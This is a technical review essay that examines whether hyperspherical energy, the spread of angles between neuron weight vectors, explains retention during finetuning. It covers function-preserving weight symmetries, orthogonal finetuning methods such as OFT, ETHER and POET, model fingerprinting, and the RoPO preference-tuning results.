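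*GaugeQuant* (2026) uses part of this freedom, one rotation per key-value head, to make models easier to store at low precision. According to the paper, the weights cannot fully absorb a rotation of the feed-forward block's hidden units because of the nonlinear function applied to them.

The residual stream has symmetries too. *HuRef* (Zeng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) points out that a developer can reorder the stream's coordinates throughout the model. *AWM* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) adds sign flips, which are preserved by RMSNorm, the normalisation step in most recent models. Flipping a coordinate reverses the neuron vectors that write to it, so the energies of the output and down matrices can change.

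### Same outputs, different energy

Take a head with two dimensions whose value and output matrices are both the identity, and insert a matrix $C$:

$$C=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_VC=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad C^{-1}W_O=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The value vectors were (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are 90 degrees apart and have an energy of 1.41. They are now (1, 0) and (1, 1), which are 45 degrees apart and have an energy of 2.61. For the input (3, 5), the values change from (3, 5) to (3, 8). The new output matrix subtracts the first number from the second, which gives back (3, 5). The same happens for every input, and between the two matrices the head only takes an average, so the network's outputs do not change.

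The angle between the output matrix's neuron vectors grows from 90 to 135 degrees, and the matrix's energy falls from 1.41 to 1.08. The sum of the two energies also changes, rising from 2.83 to 3.70.

Larger heads have the same freedom. If $G$ is the Gram matrix of a head's value vectors, inserting $C$ turns it into $C^\top GC$, and a suitable $C$ can produce the Gram matrix of any set of linearly independent vectors. The energy within the head can therefore take any value above its minimum while the function stays the same. Only the subspace spanned by the value vectors has to stay fixed. This matters for the preference-tuning evidence because Yang and colleagues plotted the energy of query and value vectors.

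### Same energy, different outputs

The computation can just as easily change while the energy stays the same. Rotating the original value vectors, (1, 0) and (0, 1), by 90 degrees turns them into (0, 1) and (−1, 0). They are still perpendicular and still have an energy of 1.41, but if the output matrix is left unchanged, the input (3, 5) now gives (5, −3).

In 4,096 dimensions, a random rotation leaves almost every vector nearly perpendicular to its original direction, with a typical cosine of 1/64. An input that used to activate a neuron at full strength now activates it at about 1/64 of that strength, with a random sign. The rotation preserves the layer's energy, the angles between its weight vectors and its singular values, but later layers receive inputs they were not trained to handle. Large rotations have ruined image generators in practice.

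The damage comes from rotating one layer on its own. A developer can safely rotate the entire residual stream together with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, after merging the scaling factors of the normalisation steps into the matrices that follow. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026) notes that some compression methods include such a rotation. A matrix that reads from the stream ends up with the same weights whether or not the rest of the model is rotated with it, so no statistic of that matrix alone can distinguish the harmless rotation from the damaging one.

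### Which statistic survives which change

The table below shows how changing the value matrix of one head affects each statistic. The output matrix gets the inverse change, except for the input-side rotation. In the query-key row, the query matrix changes instead, and the key matrix compensates. "Same" means that the statistic keeps its value.

| | Reorder neurons | Stretch neurons unequally | Rotate on input side | Rotate on output side | Any invertible matrix on output side |
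|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | same | same | same | changes | changes |
| Histogram of angles | same | same | same | changes | changes |
| Gram matrix | same, reordered | changes | same | changes | changes |
| Singular values | same | changes | same | same | changes |
| Value-output product | same | same | changes | same | same |
| Query-key product | same | same | changes | same | same |
| Network's outputs (value and output matrices) | same | same | change | same | same |

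Energy and the outputs disagree in the last three columns. The value-output product changes exactly when the outputs do.

A rotation on the input side, $RW$, turns all the neuron vectors together, while a rotation on the output side, $WP$, mixes them with one another. For example, the neuron vectors (2, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular. Mixing them through 45 degrees gives (1.41, −0.71) and (1.41, 0.71), which are 53 degrees apart. This raises the energy from 1.41 to 2.24 but leaves the singular values at 2 and 1. Rotary embeddings allow this change within a pair of query neurons, so the energy of a query matrix can also change while the network computes the same thing.

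Rotating a matrix on both sides does not change its singular values. Qiu and colleagues use a theorem that, for non-square matrices, two-sided rotations and reflections are the only linear changes that always preserve the largest singular value. But a general $C$ also stretches, so the function determines the singular values of the product of $W_V$ and $W_O$ but not those of each matrix separately.

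In models with rotary embeddings, the query-key product $W_QW_K^\top$ does not fully determine a head's attention scores. The score between tokens $m$ and $n$ uses $W_QR_{m-n}W_K^\top$, so the plain product covers only distance zero. Inserting an arbitrary invertible matrix $C$ and its inverse between $W_Q$ and $W_K^\top$ preserves the plain product but generally changes the scores at every other distance. Fully describing the head's scores takes one product per head dimension, or two for each rotating pair.

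Orthogonal finetuning rotates on the input side, so it preserves the whole Gram matrix. The method of Yang and colleagues also trains the lengths of the neuron vectors, which lets the diagonal of the Gram matrix change but still fixes every angle. Because both methods fix every angle, success with either is weak evidence that energy in particular matters. A direct test would have to keep the total energy fixed while letting the individual angles change.

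### A precedent in the debate over flat minima

A similar argument arose earlier over flat minima, places where small changes to the weights barely raise the loss. Many researchers believed that a network does better on new data if its training ends in one. In 2017, Dinh and colleagues showed that rescaling the weights can change common measures of flatness without changing the function the network computes.

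Rescaling a network's weights can change the curvature of its loss without changing what it computes. Suppose a network computes $abx$, with a loss of $(ab-1)^2/2$. At $a=b=1$, the loss is zero and its greatest curvature, $a^2+b^2$, is 2. At $a=10$, $b=0.1$, the function and loss are the same, but the greatest curvature is 100.01. Both networks give identical answers on all new data, so curvature measured this way can't be what makes a network generalise. Flatness might still correlate with good generalisation among networks produced by ordinary training, and some researchers have tried to define measures that rescaling cannot change. Hyperspherical energy can also change while the network computes the same function, though it too might correlate with generalisation.

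Relying on statistics that can change while the network computes the same thing can lead to bad pruning decisions. Engineers often remove attention heads to make a model smaller, and some choose the heads by the size of their gradients (how strongly the loss responds to their weights). In the gradient study, Kim rescaled matrices head by head, checked that predictions stayed the same, and ranked the heads again. Across 66 tests on text classifiers, the top three heads before and after rescaling had a median of one head in common. For one sentiment classifier, the two rankings disagreed on four of the 22 heads to remove. The two pruned models scored 94.84% and 50.92%, and the lower score is close to chance.

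### Fingerprints that survive finetuning

A company may finetune an open language model, disguise it by altering the weights without changing what the model computes, and present it as its own work. Proving that the model was copied requires quantities that stay the same under both changes.

Zeng, Zhou and colleagues first made a crude comparison by putting all of a model's weights into one vector and computing its cosine similarity with LLaMA-7B's. Ten descendants of LLaMA-7B, some of them further pretrained in Chinese, scored between 99.58% and 99.98%. Four independently trained models of the same size scored between 0.95% and 1.51%.

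Reordering or an inserted $C$ would spoil this score, so they also built three products that resist both:

$$\hat XW_QW_K^\top\hat X^\top,\qquad \hat XW_VW_O\hat X^\top,\qquad \hat XW_1W_2\hat X^\top .$$

Here $W_1$ and $W_2$ are the feed-forward matrices, and $\hat X$ holds the embeddings (the initial vectors) of 4,096 rare tokens. Inserted matrices cancel inside each product, and a reordering of the residual stream cancels against the embeddings. Descendants scored at least 91.35% on these products, and unrelated models scored at most 3.16%. The products are based on a list of weight changes that should preserve the network's computation. The list includes inserting any invertible matrix between queries and keys, but not all such matrices preserve LLaMA's computation, because it uses rotary embeddings.

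Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Ghost in the Transformer*, compare the singular values of the query-key and value-output products instead. They made a rescaled copy and a reordered copy of Llama-2-7B that both behaved exactly like the original. The cosine between the raw weights and the original's fell to 0.60 for the rescaled copy and 0.39 for the reordered one. The singular-value similarity score was 0.976 for both, the same as for Vicuna, an ordinary finetuned descendant.

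The AWM method of Zeng, Chen and colleagues first uses the word embeddings to work out any reordering and sign flips, then compares query and key matrices with a similarity measure that rotations don't change. The method separated 60 related pairs of models from 90 unrelated ones without error, even though some of the related models had gone through reinforcement learning or further pretraining on up to 5.5 trillion tokens.

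These results show that parts of a model's weight geometry are very durable. This is useful for a fingerprint, which should match whether or not the descendant has forgotten anything. But a score that is nearly the same for every descendant can't be used to tell which of them lost the ability to sort queries. A measure of forgetting has to ignore function-preserving changes, as a good fingerprint does, and still respond to small changes in the function.

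### Does a shared starting point rescue energy?

Ordinary finetuning does not insert an arbitrary matrix and its inverse. If every model in a comparison starts from the same reference model, energy might still be informative for the weight changes that training produces, even though a developer could change energy without changing what the network computes.

The geometry gives this reply some support. In a head with 4,096 inputs and 128 dimensions, the value and output matrices have about 1.05 million weights between them, and 16,384 independent directions are free. A random small change would have only 1.6% of its squared length along the free directions. Plain gradient descent avoids them altogether at each step, because the loss is constant along them and the gradient has no component there. In the limit of very small steps, it follows that

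$$W_V^\top W_V-W_OW_O^\top$$

stays constant throughout training. The Gram matrix of the value vectors can then change only by exactly as much as $W_OW_O^\top$ does, so it can't drift on its own.

But developers usually train language models with Adam or a variant, which breaks the rule by adjusting the step size for each weight separately. In the trajectory paper, Kim proves that no standard optimiser keeps two equivalent copies of a model equivalent when both use the same learning rate. Kim's smallest example is a network that computes $ab$, with a loss that pushes the product towards zero. Adam's first step lowers each weight by the learning rate, say 0.01. The product then falls from 1 to 0.980 if the weights start at (1, 1), but to 0.899 if they start at (10, 0.1).

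Kim also paused the training of a language model with 124 million weights, rescaled pairs of matrices against each other, and resumed. The validation loss barely changed at the restart, but by the end perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) was 3.78 higher than in an unmodified run. Periodically rebalancing the pairs brought it to within 0.02 of that run. So a property of the weights that doesn't affect what a model computes now can affect what it learns next, which is a reason to look beyond strict invariants of the function. The result doesn't support using energy, though, because multiplying a whole matrix by one number leaves all its angles, and therefore its energy, unchanged.

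Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, found that reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers tended to change the same weights in runs from one starting model, even with different data and algorithms. In the query matrix of one layer, the average overlap between five runs was 0.58, against 0.43 expected by chance. They then inserted a function-preserving rotation between the value and output matrices of two layers in a model with 4 billion weights, and also shuffled the heads in one of those layers. After training, the overlap with a run of the unmodified model had dropped to chance in those two layers and stayed high in the others.

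Zhu and colleagues call this strong causal evidence that the pretrained geometry steers the updates. The evidence is weaker than it looks because their measure compares weights position by position, and the rotation changes what every position in the affected heads represents. Even if training had changed the function in the same way, the weight changes would have appeared at different positions. Rotating the trained weights back before comparing them would be a fairer test. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of angles. The rotation generally changes the angles in the value matrix, where it acts on the output side, but preserves all of them in the output matrix, where it acts on the input side.

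Zeng, Zhou and colleagues finetuned LLaMA-7B on the data for Alpaca, an early instruction-following model, and added a penalty that pushed the weights away from their original direction. When the cosine similarity to the original weights had fallen to 97.13%, average benchmark accuracy was 40.25%, compared with 62.54% for the normal Alpaca. They conclude that a model can hardly keep its abilities unless its weights stay close to the base model's.

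This holds for their penalty, which moves the weights for no useful purpose, but not for training in general. Llemma, a working mathematics model, was made by further pretraining Llama-2-7B at length. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, its raw cosine with Llama-2-7B is 0.51, lower than the 0.60 of the rescaled copy. A drop in raw cosine can therefore mean that the model was ruined, that it was successfully trained further, or that it still computes the same thing, depending on how the weights moved.

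The shared-start reply works best when several runs start from one reference model, use the same optimiser and have no processing afterwards. It is much weaker across base models, which may start with different balances between their matrices. Kim examined eight public models for the gradient study and found that their paired matrices were already out of balance, by factors between 0.837 and 1.077. An energy threshold that works for one model family may therefore fail for another. Some compression tools also routinely rescale adjacent layers, which alone can make a compressed model's energy differ from the original's.

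Even within one family of runs, researchers can check how much the free directions contribute, for example by putting every head into a standard form before measuring anything. The value-output product factors as $W_VW_O=U\Sigma V^\top$, where $\Sigma$ holds its singular values and $U$ and $V$ its singular vectors, and the standard form sets $W_V=U\Sigma^{1/2}$ and $W_O=\Sigma^{1/2}V^\top$. The head still computes the same thing, but its value vectors are now always perpendicular, so the energy within the head is the same for every model. If the energy in the original weights rises after preference tuning and the rise goes along with forgetting, the product must have changed too, and measuring its singular values and singular vectors is more direct.

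## Where did the idea come from, and did it survive a controlled test?

Hyperspherical energy was first used in machine learning to train image classifiers from scratch, where there is no earlier ability to protect. Neurons in large networks often learn nearly the same thing, and in 2018 Liu and colleagues tried to fix this by adding the energy to the training loss as a penalty. They expected networks with lower energy to do better on new images.

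On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the penalty reduced a nine-layer network's test error from 28.13% to between 26.16% and 27.15%, depending on the exponent. A 15-layer network trained successfully only with the penalty. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, the penalty reduced an 18-layer network's error from 32.95% to 32.50%. An older penalty that pushes neuron vectors towards right angles reduced it to 32.61%, so about three quarters of the ImageNet gain could be had without using the energy.

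A neuron and its negation are redundant, but the energy of such a pair is low. Liu and colleagues therefore also tried a variant that gives each neuron a virtual partner pointing the opposite way and includes the partners in the energy. Two neurons then have the lowest energy when they are at right angles. This variant did slightly better on ImageNet, with an error of 32.45%, but the later finetuning papers define energy without the partners.

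A penalty is only one term in the loss, so training may leave the energy well above its minimum. Orthogonal over-parameterized training, introduced in 2020, avoids this problem by freezing random neurons and training a rotation they share. Liu and colleagues tried several ways of keeping the trained matrix a rotation, including the Cayley formula, which became the core of orthogonal finetuning. Both papers measured how well a network handles new examples of the task it trained on, so neither provides evidence about forgetting.

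### Carrying the idea over to trained models

Qiu and colleagues introduced the question of forgetting in a 2023 paper that used Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text. Users often want to teach the model something new from a few photographs, such as what their cat looks like. Too much training ruins the model. The usual precaution is a small learning rate, which keeps the weights close to their starting values.

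Qiu and colleagues argued that distance from the starting weights does not fully capture what a model retains, and proposed the change in energy as a better measure. They aimed to keep the energy fixed because minimising it might destroy what the model had learned.

Qiu and colleagues' first evidence came from an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. They trained one in the ordinary way on 1,000 photographs of flowers. Each neuron in its convolutional layers takes one small patch of the image as input. At test time, they computed each neuron's output using either only the lengths of the neuron vector and the patch or only the cosine of the angle between them. The cosines gave almost perfect reconstructions, with some distortion of colour, and the lengths gave nothing useful.

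They took this as a sign that the angles store most of an image's meaning. But these are angles between neuron vectors and their inputs, whereas hyperspherical energy depends on the angles between neuron vectors. Rotating all the neurons together changes the cosines in the demonstration but not the energy. The demonstration gives some reason to finetune the directions of neurons and not their lengths, which is one way Qiu and colleagues use it. But because it never varied the angles between neurons, it gives no reason to hold them fixed.

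The failure of the lengths is also weak evidence about how a network stores its knowledge, because keeping only the lengths discards the pattern in each patch, and almost any network would fail without it. Suppose two neurons have weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), and two patches are (3, 4) and (4, 3). Both neurons have length 1 and both patches have length 5, so the lengths alone give an output of 5 in all four cases, and the patches become indistinguishable. The cosines with the two neurons still differ between the patches. They are 0.6 and 0.8 respectively for the first patch, and 0.8 and 0.6 for the second.

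### How orthogonal finetuning builds its rotation

Orthogonal finetuning (OFT) multiplies a layer's pretrained weights $W_0$ by a trainable rotation $R$. An ordinary gradient step would soon turn $R$ into something other than a rotation. Qiu and colleagues avoid this by training a different matrix, $Q$, and computing $R$ from it with the Cayley formula:

$$R = (I+Q)(I-Q)^{-1}, \qquad Q^\top = -Q .$$

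The condition on $Q$ means that its diagonal is zero and every entry below the diagonal is minus its mirror image above. Training can set the entries above the diagonal to anything at all, and $R$ will still be a rotation. This works because transposing swaps $I+Q$ and $I-Q$, and the order in which we multiply these two doesn't matter:

$$R^\top R = (I+Q)^{-1}(I-Q)(I+Q)(I-Q)^{-1} = I .$$

In two dimensions, $Q$ has a single free number $q$, and $R$ turns every vector by $2\arctan q$. For $q = 0.5$,

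$$Q=\begin{pmatrix}0&-0.5\\0.5&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad R=\begin{pmatrix}0.6&-0.8\\0.8&0.6\end{pmatrix},$$

which is a turn of 53 degrees. Training starts from $Q = 0$, where $R$ is the identity and the model is exactly the pretrained one. The formula cannot produce reflections, but Qiu and colleagues found that this made no difference in practice.

A full rotation of 4,096 inputs has 8,386,560 free parameters, about half as many as a square weight matrix of that size. To reduce this, OFT divides the inputs into groups and gives each group its own small rotation, so $R$ has blocks along the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. With 256 groups of 16 inputs, $R$ is still a rotation but has only 30,720 free parameters.

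Smaller blocks limit what the model can learn. Qiu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion to generate images that follow a given layout, such as a map showing which areas are sky and which are road. They scored the images by mean intersection over union (mIoU), which measures the overlap between the requested layout and the one a separate model detects in the image. The mIoU was 27.18 with two blocks, 24.09 with eight and 21.0 with sixteen, while the energy was the same in all three cases.

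Training can optionally also rescale each neuron vector, giving $W = RW_0D$, where $D$ is a diagonal matrix of positive numbers. Rescaling slightly improved FID, from 30.8 to 30.2. FID measures how far a set of generated images is from a set of real ones, so lower is better. The conference version of the paper misprinted the formula as $DRW_0$, which would stretch the input coordinates and change the angles. The authors have since corrected it, and their code always used the correct formula.

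On the layout task, OFT outperformed LoRA, a popular method that adds a small trainable correction to frozen weights, by 27.06 to 22.98. When Qiu and colleagues taught the model new subjects, ordinary finetuning produced collapsed images after 2,000 steps, but OFT did not.

After 9,000 steps, however, OFT collapsed too. A constrained version, COFT, still produced good images at that point. Both methods kept the energy constant, but COFT also limits how far $R$ can move from the identity. The comparison consists only of example pictures, yet even one collapse shows that constant energy does not guarantee that a model keeps its abilities.

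### Removing the rotation constraint

Qiu and colleagues tested whether the rotation constraint matters in image generation guided by a control picture, by removing the constraint and changing nothing else. Without it, their model failed to generate any realistic image.

Bini, Roth and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test in *ETHER* and got a very different result. Their control, Naive, multiplies the pretrained weights by a matrix with the same block structure as OFT's. The matrix also starts as the identity, but training can change every entry in its blocks freely. They ran Naive on the subject and layout tasks at the learning rates they used for OFT.

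| Measure | OFT | Without the rotation constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Resemblance to the new subject (DINO) | 0.652 | 0.648 |
| Match to the text prompt (CLIP-T) | 0.241 | 0.245 |
| Variety of images (LPIPS) | 0.725 | 0.730 |
| Match to the requested layout (mIoU) | 24.5 | 24.3 |
| Distance from real images (FID, lower is better) | 31.1 | 29.9 |

Only the unconstrained version changed the energy, but the two versions performed almost equally well. Differences this small could easily be noise, so the test can't rule out a slight benefit from the rotation. It is strong evidence against a benefit as large as the one Qiu and colleagues reported, because a model that cannot generate a realistic image would have scored far worse.

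The unconstrained control was also at a disadvantage, because it had more than twice as many free parameters that could damage the model. A block with $b$ rows has $b^2$ free parameters, while a rotation of the same size has $b(b-1)/2$. This comparison is close to the fair test that the causal claim needs.

It is unclear why the two groups disagree, but the learning rate may be the reason. Bini and colleagues found that OFT and the control worked best over the same range of learning rates but behaved differently at high ones, so the control in the 2023 paper may have been trained at too high a rate. A different starting matrix could also explain the disagreement.

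### ETHER, ETHER+ and the case for distance

Bini and colleagues also proposed two methods. ETHER reflects all the neuron vectors of a layer in the same mirror, using the matrix $H = I - 2uu^\top$, where $u$ is a trainable vector of length one. Reflections preserve angles, so the energy does not change. The distance between $H$ and the identity (the square root of the sum of squared differences between entries) is always 2, so training can adjust the direction of the mirror but not the size of the change.

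ETHER+ relaxes this by using two trainable vectors of length one:

$$H^+ = I - uu^\top + vv^\top .$$

If $u$ and $v$ are equal, they cancel and $H^+$ changes nothing. If they are perpendicular, $H^+$ removes the part of each neuron vector that lies along $u$ and doubles the part along $v$. For example, with $u = (1, 0)$ and $v = (0, 1)$, the neuron vectors (2, 1) and (1, 2) become (0, 2) and (0, 4). They were 37 degrees apart and now point in the same direction, so their energy has become infinite, yet the distance from $H^+$ to the identity is only $\sqrt2$, its maximum. Bini and colleagues, who give a looser limit of 2, apply such a matrix on both sides of the weights.

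ETHER+ changed the energy even more than the unconstrained control did, and it had the best scores. Its mIoU on the layout task was 27.3, against 24.5 for OFT, and its subject resemblance was 0.666, against 0.652. It used about a thirtieth as many trainable parameters as OFT. Qiu and colleagues reported an mIoU of 27.06 for OFT, but they used a different model to judge the layouts, so the scores are comparable only within each paper. ETHER, which keeps the energy fixed, matched OFT on layouts with 24.6 but scored only 0.567 on resemblance.

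Bini and colleagues also applied random transformations of each kind to Stable Diffusion without any training. Large random rotations wrecked the images, although rotations cannot change the energy. ETHER and ETHER+ left the images recognisable even at full strength. When the team raised the learning rate tenfold on the subject task, OFT and the unconstrained control both produced images that no longer matched the text prompt, even though OFT keeps the energy fixed.

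They conclude that energy matters less than the 2023 paper suggested and that distance from the starting point matters more. The evidence for the first claim is good on these tasks, because a method can change the energy and still perform well, or preserve it and ruin the model.

The case for distance is plausible but not as well tested. The random rotations support it, as does the fact that COFT still worked at 9,000 steps. COFT also gives the most direct comparison, because loosening its limit gradually shifts the model's behavior from that of the pretrained model to that of one trained with OFT. ETHER+'s high scores are weaker evidence because it differs from OFT in several other ways, including a learning rate a hundred times higher on the layout task, so the limit on distance may not explain them.

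More distance can also help a model learn. When Bini and colleagues applied ETHER+ to only one side of the weights, which limits how far they can move, subject resemblance fell from 0.666 to 0.618. Large changes are sometimes harmless, as when they leave the model's function unchanged. Distance is probably best understood as a limit on the possible damage, since a small enough change can't do much harm.

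A more serious limitation for retention is that none of the controlled test's scores covers pictures unrelated to the new task, where forgetting might be worse. Resemblance and layout scores measure how well the model learned the new task. Scores for prompt matching and variety come closer to measuring retention, because to draw a new cat on a beach, the model must still be able to draw beaches. The unconstrained control scored slightly higher on both. The comparison also used learning rates that already suited OFT, so it provides little evidence about whether a rotation would help when the learning rate is badly chosen.

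It is also unclear how far the result applies to language models. Bini and colleagues finetuned Llama-2-7B on sample instructions and answers, then tested it on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The score rose from 41.81 to 42.92 with OFT and to 44.87 with ETHER+. They did not include the unconstrained control in this experiment, and every method improved on the original model's average score, so there was no overall loss for a fixed energy to prevent. Preference tuning changes a model differently, partly by making rejected answers less likely, and may cause losses that these experiments would not reveal. The controlled test gives some reason to doubt that energy is what protects a model during preference tuning, but it isn't conclusive.

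### What became of the energy argument

Liu, Qiu and colleagues, who developed OFT, have kept the premise for finetuning. Their slides for *Parameter-Efficient Orthogonal Finetuning via Butterfly Factorization*, a later version of the method, list as the key idea that finetuning should preserve the angles between neurons.

For pretraining, Qiu and colleagues now preserve the singular values of the weights (the spectrum) instead of the energy. Their 2025 method, POET, does this by rotating the weights on both sides. They describe OFT as the special case with no rotation on the output side. They still credit OFT's success at finetuning to constant energy, although OFT also preserves the singular values.

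POET learns large rotations. Qiu and colleagues applied them to a fixed test vector during training and found that the cosine between the rotated vector and the original settled between 0.60 and 0.65, a turn of about 50 degrees. Rotations this large do no harm in pretraining, where the weights start out random and all the layers learn together.

Energy reappears in work on model merging, which combines several finetuned versions of a model into one, usually by adding up their weight changes. Yang, Shi and Liu (2026), in *Orthogonal Model Merging*, write that preserving the energy plays a critical role in preventing forgetting, citing the OFT papers. Their method merges rotations instead of adding weight changes. It converts each model's $R$ back into $Q$, averages the $Q$ matrices, scales up the average to compensate for parts that cancelled, and converts it into a single rotation.

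Five versions of Llama-3.1-8B, each trained on a different task with orthogonal finetuning (OFT), were merged into one model. The merged model averaged 46.25% on the five tasks, compared with 44.97% for the best merge made by adding weight changes. On two tests of more general ability, it averaged 41.80%, compared with 40.78%.

Their comparison of different ways to merge rotations makes it doubtful that constant energy explains this. Averaging the $Q$ matrices without scaling up the result gave 41.01%, and multiplying the five rotations together gave 40.76%. Both merges have exactly the same energy as the successful one. Two of the ordinary merges, which do not preserve the energy, scored higher, at 44.61% and 44.97%. On a mathematics test, the multiplied version scored only 8.60%, compared with 17.80% for the original model, a drop that Yang and colleagues attribute to excessive rotation.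 The amount of rotation seems to have mattered more than whether the energy stayed constant.

*Orthogonal Yet Coupled*, by a separate group (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), also merged five OFT versions of Llama-3.1-8B and measured the angles. Staying closer to the angles of the five finetuned models did not reliably give a better merged model. The paper's own method averaged 58.60% on the five tasks, and the method that merges rotations averaged 57.32%. Adding the weight changes kept the angles closer to those of the finetuned models than the paper's own method did, but scored 54.04%. Two other methods distorted the angles much more and scored 55.82% and 56.18%.

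Wang and colleagues also split each weight change into an "orientation" part and a "structural" part, and found that a merge with only the structural part did better, at 55.56% against 51.90%. Their split must depend on something other than whether a change preserves angles, because OFT only rotates neuron vectors, and the structural part of its changes was still the larger one by their measure.

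OFT only rotates all the neuron vectors in a layer together, so before merging, each of the five finetuned models has the same angles between those vectors as the original Llama, apart from rounding. The original averaged 46.19% on the five tasks, and the finetuned models, each tested on its own task, averaged 59.32%. The angles between neurons within a layer therefore do not track this 13-point gain.

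## What does preference tuning do to the angles, and does fixing them protect knowledge?

The controlled test of fixed angles used an image generator. Most of the direct evidence on preference tuning of language models comes from one study by Yang and colleagues (not the group that merged rotations), who released two quite different versions of it, in 2024 and 2025. They measured how DPO affects hyperspherical energy, built a training method that keeps the energy fixed, and tested how much the resulting models forgot.

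### How the energy changes under DPO

In both versions, the models first went through supervised finetuning (SFT) on sample conversations, then DPO on UltraFeedback, a large collection of answers rated by GPT-4.

The 2024 version adds up the size of the energy change over a set of layers,

$$\sum_{l}\big|\mathrm{HE}(W_1^l)-\mathrm{HE}(W_0^l)\big|,$$

where $W_0^l$ and $W_1^l$ are a layer's weights before and after DPO. The sum was generally larger when $\beta$ was smaller. Because a fall in energy counts as much as a rise, the sum shows how much the energy moved and not whether the neurons crowded together. For the direction of the change, Yang and colleagues looked at individual layers at $\beta = 0.1$. The energy rose in the middle and high layers, mainly in the query and value matrices. In the low layers it fluctuated a lot.

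The 2025 version plots the energy of the query and value matrices in layers 0 and 1 only. SFT lowered it and DPO raised it, with a larger rise at smaller $\beta$. These layers are among the low ones that the 2024 version described as unstable, and the plot omits the middle and high layers, where the 2024 version reported rises. The 2025 result is therefore compatible with the 2024 result but doesn't confirm it.

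The trend with $\beta$ is weak evidence that angles matter. A smaller $\beta$ lets DPO push the model further from its reference, so almost any measure of change should grow, including the distance the weights have moved. The opposite signs for SFT and DPO are more interesting. Yang and colleagues take them to mean that SFT adds knowledge and spreads the neurons out, while DPO damages knowledge stored in the angles. But an untrained network also has low energy, so a fall in energy doesn't necessarily mean the model has learned something. SFT and DPO also differ in their data and loss, and either could explain the difference in sign.

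The 2025 version also shows the neuron vectors with t-SNE, a method that plots high-dimensional points in two dimensions and keeps close neighbours close where possible. After DPO, the query vectors of layer 0 look denser along the vertical axis. With the new method, their arrangement looks intact. But the axes of a t-SNE plot have no fixed meaning, and the plot depends only on distances between points. Rotating all the vectors together preserves those distances, so the plot would look much the same even if the rotation had ruined the model.

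### How RoPO rotates the weights

The method is called RoPO, for weights-rotated preference optimization. It keeps the DPO loss but restricts how the weights can change. Each neuron vector is split into a length $m_i$ and a direction $\hat w_i$. Training can change each length separately, but it can only turn the directions together, by a shared rotation $R$:

$$z_i = m_i\,(R\,\hat w_i)^\top x, \qquad R=\tilde G_1\tilde G_2\tilde H .$$

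The factor $\tilde H$ acts first. It is a product of two reflections,

$$\tilde H = (I-2u_1u_1^\top)(I-2u_2u_2^\top),$$

with trainable vectors $u_1$ and $u_2$ of length one. Two reflections in a row make a rotation in the plane of $u_1$ and $u_2$, by twice the angle between them. The vectors start out equal, so at first the reflections cancel. (The main text of the 2025 version omits the second 2, which would make the second factor delete a direction instead of reflecting it. The proof in the appendix uses two proper reflections.)

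The other two factors consist of Givens rotations, each of which rotates one pair of coordinates and leaves the rest unchanged. $\tilde G_2$ pairs coordinate 2 with 3, 4 with 5, and so on. $\tilde G_1$ then pairs 1 with 2, 3 with 4, and so on. All the angles start at zero.

Beyond a few dimensions, $\tilde G_1\tilde G_2$ can't always turn one vector into another of the same length, though Yang and colleagues state that it can. A vector along coordinate 1 passes through $\tilde G_2$ unchanged, and $\tilde G_1$ can only mix it with coordinate 2, so it never reaches coordinate 10. Their proof applies the rotations one after another along a chain, which would carry the vector further. In practice, then, $R$ combines one turn in a freely chosen plane with many turns between neighbouring coordinates.

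RoPO can produce only a small fraction of all possible rotations. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, it trains 16,383 parameters, compared with 8.4 million for an unrestricted rotation. It applies only to the query and value matrices, which hold about a tenth of the weights in each layer of Llama-3-8B. Everything else stays frozen, so RoPO trains only 0.015% as many parameters as ordinary DPO. The 2024 version used four Givens factors and no reflections, and trained 0.0086% as many.

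### What the tuned models forgot

For the main retention test, Yang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on eight sets of commonsense questions, which brought its average accuracy to 85.0%. They then applied instruction tuning and preference tuning and retested it on the same eight sets. The table below also gives each model's win rate against GPT-4, corrected for answer length, on the 805 instructions in AlpacaEval 2.

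| Method | Main difference from DPO | Average on the eight old tasks (%) | AlpacaEval 2 win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Neither instruction nor preference tuning | 85.0 | 3.4 |
| RoPO | Trains only a shared rotation and the lengths | 85.4 | 13.7 |
| IPO | Aims for a fixed gap between the answers | 85.1 | 7.6 |
| DPO with LoRA | Trains a small correction to frozen weights | 85.0 | 9.4 |
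| WPO | Reweights pairs to imitate the model's own answers | 84.3 | 13.5 |
| SamPO | Removes the extra influence of long answers | 84.2 | 13.0 |
| DPO | – | 83.8 | 11.6 |
| KTO | Maximises a measure of each answer's usefulness | 76.2 | 8.0 |
| SimPO | Has no reference model | 70.5 | 12.7 |
| R-DPO | Adds a penalty for length | 70.4 | 11.4 |

RoPO has the best score in both columns. Ordinary DPO, whose energy rise motivated the approach, lost only 1.2 points. The large losses came from SimPO, R-DPO and KTO, and neither version reports how the energy changed under any of these. If energy tracks forgetting, it should have risen much more under SimPO and R-DPO than under DPO. Yang and colleagues could have checked this easily, since they had already trained all these models.

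It's also doubtful that the large drops in score reflect lost knowledge. About 70% of R-DPO's total drop, and 60% of SimPO's, comes from two of the eight tasks. One is BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions on which the starting model scored 74.2%, SimPO 33.6% and R-DPO 25.3%. A model that had forgotten every relevant fact but still answered yes or no could get about half right by guessing. When Yang and colleagues read some of the responses, they found models that wrote out the content of an option instead of choosing one, or replied "Sorry, I don't know." They conclude that these models had partly forgotten the format of the task. This makes the models less useful, but the facts may still be in the weights.

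The baseline is unclear too. The 85.0% comes from before instruction tuning, so some of the losses in the table may have happened before preference tuning began. The 2024 version has a row labelled SFT with an average of 57.9%, which the 2025 version omits. This row probably describes an instruction-tuned model that never trained on the eight tasks. If it described the model just before preference tuning, DPO on chat preferences would have raised average accuracy by 26 points, and accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation, from 45% to 94%. Neither version therefore seems to report accuracy just before preference tuning, which is the score most needed to measure its effect.

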